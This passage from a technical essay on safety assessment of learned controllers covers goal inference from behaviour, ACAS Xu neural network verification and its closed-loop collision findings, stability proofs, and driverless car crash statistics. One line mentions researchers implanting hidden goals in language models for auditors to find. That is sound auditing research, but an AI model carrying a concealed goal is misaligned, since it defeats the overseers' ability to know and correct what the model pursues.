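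| 0 | 0 | Disconnects whatever the reward | Disconnect |

Observing more alarms cannot distinguish these explanations, but they predict different behaviour if the developers keep the reward and install a planner that reliably takes the action with the highest reward. Under the first explanation, the controller still disconnects the machine. Under the second, it leaves every compromised machine connected, and under the third, the reward favours neither action.

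Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not rule out contrived ones. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The explanations that people find reasonable, with a sensible goal and a list of specific human biases, are longer than the degenerate ones. The argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable language, and nobody knows how to define "reasonable" precisely. They conclude that an observer must make assumptions about what agents plausibly want or how they plan.

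This result concerns inference from the policy alone. In ordinary software, a programmer could read the code to see whether it maximises or minimises reward. In a neural network, an assessor would first have to find the computation that scores the actions. Researchers practise this task by implanting goals in language models and asking auditors to find them.

An agent's beliefs can be as hard to separate from its goals as its planner is. Levine describes an agent that chooses between treatment A, which works for one type of patient, and treatment B, which works for another. The assessor varies the proportion of the second type and notes where the agent switches treatments. Suppose it switches from A to B when that proportion reaches 60 per cent. If the agent values all cures equally, it must believe that A is 1.5 times as effective for the first type as B is for the second. If it believes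 the treatments are equally effective, it must value curing the first type 1.5 times as much as curing the second. The assessor can't tell these two agents apart from the switching point alone, even though better medical data might correct the first, while the second discriminates between patients.

### When a safety claim needs the goal

The three explanations in the table are equally good for the claim "this controller disconnects a machine whenever an alarm goes off". If the assessor knows the policy over the whole operating envelope, and nobody changes the controller, knowing its goal doesn't help predict its actions. The assessor still needs a model of the plant to predict the effects of those actions. The policy over the whole envelope may also be hard to establish, for the same reasons that a hidden state or a rare trigger is hard to find.

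A controller's policy inside the envelope may predict very little about what it will do outside. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its current patients. It now has to treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20 per cent of the new patients and the second for 80 per cent. In the other, the first succeeds for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. The assessor knows that the AI is trying to maximise good outcomes, but cannot tell which treatment it will choose, because the choice also depends on the AI's model, which the assessor does not know.

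An assessor can still use behaviour to rule out some actions in new conditions. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact test for this, which is easier to pass if the new condition was already common in the earlier data. For example, if most of the original patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces, the assessor would have seen how the treatments work at that level. The test assumes that the AI acts optimally under its own model, so it cannot resolve the ambiguity between reward and planner.

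An assessor also needs to know the controller's goal to make a claim that will still hold after an upgrade. Developers routinely give an agent a better planner, more time to compute or new tools, and each of these can change the policy without changing the goal. If the network controller's planner were replaced, its record of disconnecting machines would be evidence about the old planner.

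## The ACAS Xu networks: proofs from weights and tests of the closed loop

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises an aircraft when to turn, and which way, to stay clear of another. Researchers don't have to infer its goal or its memory from its behaviour, because its designers wrote down the costs it should minimise and it stores only its last piece of advice. An early version runs on neural networks small enough to analyse exactly. Since 2017 researchers have used those networks to work out what a proof from a controller's weights can establish and what it leaves unproven about the closed loop.

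The designers treated an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions with uncertain results, and calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, which produced a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, report that the table's size caused concern because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. The developers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

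The system has seven inputs. Five describe the geometry: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which takes one of nine values, and the previous advisory, which takes one of five. These two select one of 45 networks (9 × 5). The selected network receives the five geometric inputs and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

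### How Reluplex proves a property

Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If an assessor knew which case applied to every neuron, they could treat the network as linear and check a property with standard linear programming. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

A network with two neurons shows how a verifier avoids most of them. Let

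y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

and suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The verifier assumes the opposite, y > 1, and looks for an x that fits. If the first neuron is active, x is at least 0, so the second neuron outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If the first neuron is inactive, x is at most 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1. Both cases contradict the assumption, so the property holds for every x in the range. Two neurons have four combinations of cases, but a single split settled both.

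Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, also postpones its splits. It starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks proved | Networks refuted | Ran out of time |
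|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
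| Four further properties, each for one network | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The 35 refutations in the second row were harmless. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst after a turn even when the intruder is far away. The developers accepted this behaviour, so the property had been too strict. The single refutation near the bottom was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

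The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. Reluplex uses ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and kept them small, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results.

### How far verifiers have scaled

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which verification tools get 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

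The tool α,β-CROWN won in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won the previous year. The tool calculates bounds on each layer's output from bounds on the layer before. In the two-neuron example, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple bounds put y between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 1. The tool then splits the range of x or the cases of a neuron and calculates new bounds for each part. It processes many parts in parallel on graphics processors, and it uses sloping bounds, which are tighter than the constant bounds in this example.

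The largest network in the 2026 contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The properties to be verified for it concern small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The contest's two image transformers have only about 70,000 parameters each because their designers made them shallow and narrow. Benchmarks for closed-loop properties are smaller still. One, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor with a neural controller, has 275 parameters and replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network so that a verifier can analyse the quadrotor and controller together.

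A verifier can contain errors. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the offending input, but there is no comparable check for a report that no violation exists. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one benchmark contains planted violations that standard searches have difficulty finding. Guarding against such errors matters more as verifiers become easier to write. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, took two months to build, mostly with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

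### From the network to the loop

Two of the properties that Katz and colleagues proved require a network to advise some turn when the intruder is directly ahead. A network that alternated each second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn would satisfy both properties at every moment, while the aircraft weaved along its original course into the intruder. The proof covers a single run of the network, but a collision depends on a long sequence of advisories and how the aircraft responds.

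Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop was safe. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. The system updates its advice every second, and the analysis checks for collisions at the same moments. These assumptions favour the system, so if it is unsafe under them, it cannot be safe in general.

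Bak and Tran worked backwards from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. They divided these states into 1,267,200 cells by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory, and whether the aircraft had been closing vertically. For each cell, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks there to see whether they would have given the advisory that leads into the cell. If the networks would have given it, Bak and Tran repeated the step from the earlier position; otherwise, they ruled out that history. A cell is safe if all its histories are ruled out, and unsafe if one can be traced back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active.

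Aircraft can be in infinitely many positions, so Bak and Tran changed the controller to round its measurements to a grid, initially of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, and the analysis can run the networks on every one that matters. It doesn't use the weights, and it works for networks of any size or design. Black-box access to the networks is enough for a proof here because no relevant input is left untested and the controller's only memory is one of five advisories. The analysis still needs an exact model of the plant, and the proof applies only to the controller with rounding, because the original networks might behave differently between grid points.

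The attempt at a proof failed within a minute. The search found collisions, which still occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder coming up behind, and the system turns it back into that path. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder's relative direction passes from −180 to +180 degrees. The two angles represent the same direction, but the network's input jumps sharply, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause of the collision.

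Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Such collisions are hard to avoid but not physically inevitable. An intruder approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second needs more than 46 seconds to close the initial distance to an aircraft flying at 100 feet per second. In 30 seconds, that aircraft can move about 1,900 feet sideways by turning at 3 degrees per second.

Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. They proved the rounded system safe in this range by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof failed again between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second. The proven range starts at about 590 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the guarantee would be of little use to most unmanned aircraft.

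An earlier analysis of a simpler relative of ACAS Xu worked forwards in time and calculated bounds on the networks' outputs. According to Bak and Tran, it took 227 processor-hours for a single pair of speeds, while their method took about a minute for the same speeds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. But the forward method can allow for sensor errors and a pilot's delay, which Bak and Tran assumed did not occur.

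### What simulation found

The system's developers had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size, with starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches averaged about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. With the aircraft closing vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in about 21 million encounters. At that rate, 93 per cent of batches would contain no collisions, and an assessor who ran only one batch would probably conclude that the system was safe.

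The simulations were also misleading about the speeds at which collisions could occur. In 150 million same-altitude encounters, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882 feet per second. For aircraft closing vertically, the corresponding speeds were 343 and 964 feet per second.

These counts are not accident rates, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the operating range. Estimating a rate requires a realistic mix of encounters, whereas the backward search proves only that a collision can happen, without giving its probability. Developers commonly score collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of simulated near-collisions with and without the system. The case of the aircraft that turned back into danger illustrates how a system may score well by preventing many collisions while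 causing a few that would not otherwise have happened.

Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures. A learning algorithm controls the chance events in the simulator, such as the intruder's manoeuvres, and receives a higher reward for events that lead to a near-collision and are individually probable. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method in 2015 to a prototype from the ACAS X family, to which ACAS Xu belongs. It found near-collisions with one intruder and with several, much more effectively than random simulation did. The method needs no access to the system's internal state. If it finds no failures, the assessor learns only that this search found none, whereas an empty result from the backward search is a proof.

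### The slope that samples miss

Rounding gave Bak and Tran a finite list of inputs. Without rounding, a finite set of tests cannot put an upper bound on how sharply a nonlinear controller reacts between the test points. Suppose the correct control law is u = −x, but the controller adds a triangular bump of height 1 and width 0.0001, centred on x = 0.5005. The bump rises by 1 over a distance of 0.00005, so its slope is 1/0.00005 = 20,000. An assessor who tests every multiple of 0.001 finds u = −x at every test point and estimates a slope of −1.

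If the plant obeys dx/dt = u, the correct controller brings x smoothly from 1 to zero. With the bump, x falls only to the bump's edge, where the upward push cancels the downward one, and stays just above 0.5 forever. A single run of the loop from x = 1 would expose the fault, because x passes through every value on its way down. But if a computer updates u only 50 times a second, x moves by about 0.01 per step in that region and would skip over the bump in about 99 runs out of 100.

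A ReLU network needs only five neurons to produce this control law. Two of them, max(0, −x) − max(0, x), give −x. The other three give the bump:

20,000·max(0, x − 0.50045) − 40,000·max(0, x − 0.5005) + 20,000·max(0, x − 0.50055).

These weights give an immediate upper bound on the network's slope. No neuron's own slope exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the slope of the whole network is at most 20,000 + 40,000 + 20,000 + 1 + 1 = 80,002. This is about four times the true maximum of 20,001, but it holds at every input, and splitting the ReLU cases would give the exact value. Samples give only a lower bound on the worst slope, because the controller must be at least as steep somewhere between two test points as the slope of the line joining them.

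Sampling becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and a grid with a spacing of 0.001 in each contains 10¹⁵ points. Testing them all at a million points per second would take 32 years, and the bump could still lie between grid points.

### The small-gain theorem

An upper bound on the slope can prove that a loop is stable. Measure the size of a signal by the square root of its total energy. Suppose the plant multiplies the size of any signal by at most γ₁ and the controller by at most γ₂. If a disturbance of size D enters the loop, the resulting signal at that point, of size E, consists of the disturbance plus whatever returns after one trip around the loop. Therefore

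E ≤ D + γ₁γ₂E,

and if γ₁γ₂ is less than 1,

E ≤ D/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

A limited disturbance then has a limited effect, a result known as the small-gain theorem. If the controller has no memory and outputs zero for zero input, its largest slope can serve as γ₂. With a plant gain of 0.4 and a slope of at most 2, the product is at most 0.8, so the loop amplifies disturbances by at most a factor of 5. With the slope bound of 80,002, the theorem proves stability only if the plant's gain is below 0.0000125.

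For a linear loop, the theorem requires the magnitude of the loop transfer function L to be below 1 at every frequency, which keeps L away from the critical point −1. This condition is much stricter than stability requires. The plant 1/(s+1) with a proportional gain of 9 is stable with a large margin, but the theorem can't be used to prove it because the product of the two gains is 9. The condition doesn't account for the sign and timing of the feedback, which most control loops depend on.

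A slope bound can also turn a finite set of measurements into a proof. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it decreases along every path, the system must come to rest at the target. In *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025) measure how an unknown system moves from chosen states. A bound on the slope of its dynamics limits how much its motion can vary between those states, so they add measurements only where the remaining uncertainty is too large. For a standard two-variable oscillator, they needed fewer than 500 measurements, compared with 9 million for an earlier method.

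Hsieh and colleagues' method failed on an inverted pendulum with a neural controller. The network reacted so abruptly that the slope bound was around 10,000, compared with roughly 10 to 100 for the other systems in that set of tests. After about 78,000 measurements, the method reached its limit on how finely it could divide the states and stopped without a proof. They then gave the equations to a white-box solver, which confirmed that the Lyapunov function was valid, so the pendulum was stable but the measurements had been too sparse to prove it.

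Hsieh and colleagues assume that the slope bound is known and suggest estimating it from data in future work. Such an estimate could miss a narrow bump, just as the original tests did, unless some further assumption rules one out. When the controller is a neural network, its weights can supply the bound for the controller's part of the loop.

### Combining weights with measurements

For most AI controllers, the developer knows the weights exactly and the plant only approximately. Several methods take advantage of this by replacing each neuron with a pair of lines that enclose its response. The tanh function, for instance, always lies between zero and its input. The analysis covers every function that fits between the lines, including the real one. The methods use a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices that computers can solve efficiently, to search for a Lyapunov function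 that works for all of these functions.

*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) uses this to give a neural controller a guaranteed disk margin, which allows for simultaneous errors in gain and phase. The method alternates between reinforcement learning, which changes the network to earn more reward, and a semidefinite program, which moves it to a nearby network with the required margin if it no longer has that margin. In the paper's example, a controller with 16 neurons and two memory variables moves a cart carrying a flexible rod. The required disk margin was 0.353, which guarantees at least 3 dB of gain margin and 20 degrees of phase margin. These margins are close to the limits at which the X-29A team stopped expanding the flight envelope.

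The margin reduced performance. Networks with no guarantee earned about 3,000 out of a possible reward of 4,000, the network with the margin about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same margin about 1,500. The guarantee also depends on the plant model. Junnarkar and colleagues trained the controller on a simulation of the flexible rod but calculated the margin for a rigid one, so the proof covers the bending only if the effect of the bending falls within the margin.

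Other researchers replace the plant model with recorded data. *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the plant is linear, that every state variable is measured and that the data contain no noise. Its steering example has four state variables and one input, so five measurements determine the plant's behaviour completely. With fewer than five the method found no proof, and with five or more it gave almost the same result as with a known model. The researchers also tried to prove that the vehicle would stay within a set distance of the lane centre. They succeeded for two time steps but failed at the third, because each step added to the uncertainty from the one before.

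In 2026, Zhang, Coulson and Xu, in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, extended the stability result to noisy data. The plant obeys

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise,

where A and B are unknown matrices. A noisy recording is compatible with many pairs of A and B, and the method proves stability for all of them at once, without choosing a best estimate. It requires a linear plant, measurements of the whole state, a known limit on the noise, and a controller with known weights and no memory.

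Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, whose neural controller has two layers of 32 neurons. The pendulum has two state variables, angle and angular velocity, and one input, so the recording needed only three steps of 0.02 seconds each. The method used this 0.06 seconds of data and the network's weights to prove that the pendulum returns to upright from any state inside an ellipse. The ellipse has an area of 1.76 without noise and 1.42 with it, while the full range of states considered has an area of 60. The tolerated noise was tiny, typically an error of about 0.0004 in each measurement. The proof also concerns a linearised pendulum, but a real pendulum follows the linear equation only near upright.

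Neither source of evidence was enough on its own, because the weights contain no information about the pendulum's mass or friction, and three measurements give almost no information about how the network responds to other states.

The recording must also contain enough information to identify the plant, unlike the passive recordings in the X-29A section, which were identical for two different plants. Zhang and colleagues require the measured states and actions to vary independently enough to determine A and B in the absence of noise. A strongly nonlinear network may provide this variation on its own. Close to the target, however, a smooth network behaves almost linearly, so data from the undisturbed loop can fail to meet the requirement. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future work, but an added test signal would avoid it.

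### What aviation rules ask for

Aviation regulators already accept closed-loop evidence for conventional controllers. Junnarkar and colleagues note that gain and phase margins are part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations. The software that implements a controller must meet a separate standard, DO-178C, which combines evidence from the software's behaviour and its internal structure. Developers derive tests from written requirements, then measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. If the tests leave some code unexercised, either a test is missing or the code does something not covered by any requirement.

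Structural coverage reveals very little about a neural network. The program that runs one is a few loops that multiply, add and compare with zero, so a handful of tests can exercise every line. Tests could reach full coverage of the five-neuron controller without touching the bump, because the unwanted behaviour comes from the network's parameters rather than its code. Requirements are also hard to write for a learned component, as the 35 harmless refutations of a seemingly reasonable property showed.

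Regulators have been working on rules specific to machine learning. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists a human or works alongside one, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write ARP6983/ED-324, a development standard for learned components in aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. Every proof in this section applies to a system of the first kind, because a change to the weights would require a new proof.

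## Driverless cars: how many miles establish a failure rate

A driverless car shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, and nobody has equations that predict what they will do. The proofs for ACAS Xu depended on such equations. The car's neural networks are also far too large to verify over the full range of street scenes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts a system as a black box if it is too complex to reason about explicitly, so a driverless car can be one even to the engineers who built it. An assessor can still let the car drive and count its crashes. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of miles driven and on how rare the failures are.

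### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, the assessor needs a record that a car with rate r would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing. That means

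e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower injury rate.

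The 275 million miles is the minimum, and it applies only if there are no deaths. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Even a car twice as safe as the average driver can easily fail the test, because it has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

Measuring the rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. The random error in a count of x deaths is about √x, so a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 20 per cent requires 1.96/√x = 0.2, which gives x ≈ 96. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

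Aviation has stricter targets. For a system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one unit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a target ten times as strict, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A unit that only just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 such units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

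Butler and Finelli also examined whether a program's debugging history could shorten the test. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. They found that testing is feasible for a system that rarely receives input. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. Flight controllers and cars process many inputs every second, so their tests can't be shortened this way.

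### What the assessor believed beforehand

In the 1990s, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers at City University in London, studied what an assessor can predict from a failure-free record. If the assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure the probability density for λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of another t hours without a failure is the average of e^(−λt) over that density, which is exactly one half. Ten years without a failure would therefore imply only a 50% chance of another ten failure-free years. Predicting a much longer failure-free period requires strong evidence from another source. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is relatively modest.

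In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one researcher applied this reasoning to Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The researcher argued that nobody develops a car without taking precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The answer depends heavily on how confident they were beforehand.

Suppose a car is either ten times as safe as the average driver or half as safe. The safer car has a 90 per cent chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and the more dangerous one has an 11 per cent chance. An assessor who thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after such a drive without a death, be 89 per cent confident that the car is the safer one. An assessor who started at 90 per cent should end at almost 99 per cent, and one who started at 10 per cent should end at only 47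 per cent. The starting figure has to come from simulation, analysis of the design or experience with similar software, so anyone who relies on a short driving record is also relying on that evidence.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

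| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
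| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The counts in the top three rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. They include all crashes in which something touched a moving or waiting Waymo car, whoever was at fault, but exclude crashes into legally parked ones.

Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For a count of 3, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure of 58 is right, the reduction in serious crashes is between 85 and 99 per cent. For all injury crashes, it is between 79 and 85 per cent. Chance cannot explain differences this large, so any serious doubt must be about the comparison with human drivers.

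The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported nationally. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct the human figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

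The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Teoh and colleagues chose the human benchmark and classified the crashes themselves, but depended on Waymo for the mileage and the reports.

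Data from fewer miles leave more uncertainty. In Waymo's earlier data, its cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, which is a clear difference. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate is based on three crashes and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been far lower or far higher than the human one. Waymo's later figures, from more than five times the mileage, show a large reduction in crashes with cyclists relative to human drivers.

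Insurance claims are consistent with this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, which covered 25.3 million miles. The study found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was limited to people driving recent cars, so better brakes and driver-assistance features account for little of the difference.

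The comparison with human drivers is open to several reasonable criticisms. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That cannot explain the drop in airbag deployments, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. IIHS president David Harkey, in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calls them safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

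The results also cover only one company. Others publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable driverless crashes at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but had no mileage from which to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This method does not require mileage, so the paper can include every company that files reports, but it cannot produce crash rates.

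### Whether the data settle fatalities

Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes and fewer serious crashes than the human average in these cities, but the data are not enough to establish whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, publishes no separate count of deaths, and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

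Figures for human drivers from Teoh and colleagues give a rough idea of what such a comparison would need. In the areas and years they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, drivers would have about six involvements in 271 million miles. A fleet could have at most one over that distance to show a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence.

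Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues examined, but human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none over the same distance. With such small numbers, a single event outside the car's control can change the conclusion. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes an August crash in Dallas in which a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's figures do not include this crash because they cover five areas, none of them Dallas, and end in June. Under Waymo's rules, a similar crash in Phoenix would count.

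### Finding failures in simulation

A simulator that concentrates on dangerous situations can reduce the number of miles a fleet has to drive. Corso and colleagues describe three tasks that each produce a different kind of evidence.

Falsification is a search for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system break a stated rule, such as "the car never touches a pedestrian". A disturbance might be the moment at which a simulated pedestrian steps into the road, or an error in a sensor reading. The search program uses a score that falls as the situation becomes more dangerous, often the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. It changes the disturbances, keeps the changes that lower the score, and stops when the car hits the pedestrian. The collision proves that the simulated car can fail, but the pedestrian may have moved in a way that no real person would.

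Most-likely-failure analysis adds a model of how probable each disturbance is, then searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Adaptive stress testing is one such search, and it found near-collisions in an ACAS X prototype. The analysis gives engineers a realistic fault to repair but does not give the overall probability of failure, because many less likely sequences may together contribute more to that probability.

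The third task is to estimate that probability, and importance sampling makes this practical when failures are rare. The assessor makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at the last moment in one encounter in 10,000, and the car hits 5 per cent of these pedestrians and nobody else. The probability of a collision is then 0.0001 × 0.05, or 5 in a million encounters. An assessor using ordinary random simulation would need about 10 million runs to see 50 collisions.

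Now let the simulated pedestrian step out late in half of the runs. In 2,000 runs, there are about 1,000 late steps and 50 collisions. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, the ratio of the real frequency to the simulated one. The estimate is

50 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 5 in a million,

with a standard error of about 14 per cent. The assessor has obtained the same precision with one five-thousandth of the runs.

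The estimate is accurate only if the simulator and the assumed frequencies are. If people step out late three times as often as assumed, the true risk is three times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error. If the simulated cameras work better in the dark than real ones, the 5 per cent figure may also be wrong.

Faults are harder to detect in encounters that the assessor considered safe. Suppose the car also hits one person per 100,000 ordinary encounters, perhaps because it does not recognise someone pushing a bicycle. The true risk is then 15 in a million. But the 1,000 ordinary runs have a 99 per cent chance of containing no such collision, so the assessor will almost certainly report 5 in a million and believe the error is about 14 per cent. One such collision would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to about 1,000 in a million. Over many repetitions the estimates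 would average out to the true risk, but nearly all of them would be badly wrong. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, note that the estimate is unbiased only if the assessor also runs some obviously safe cases.

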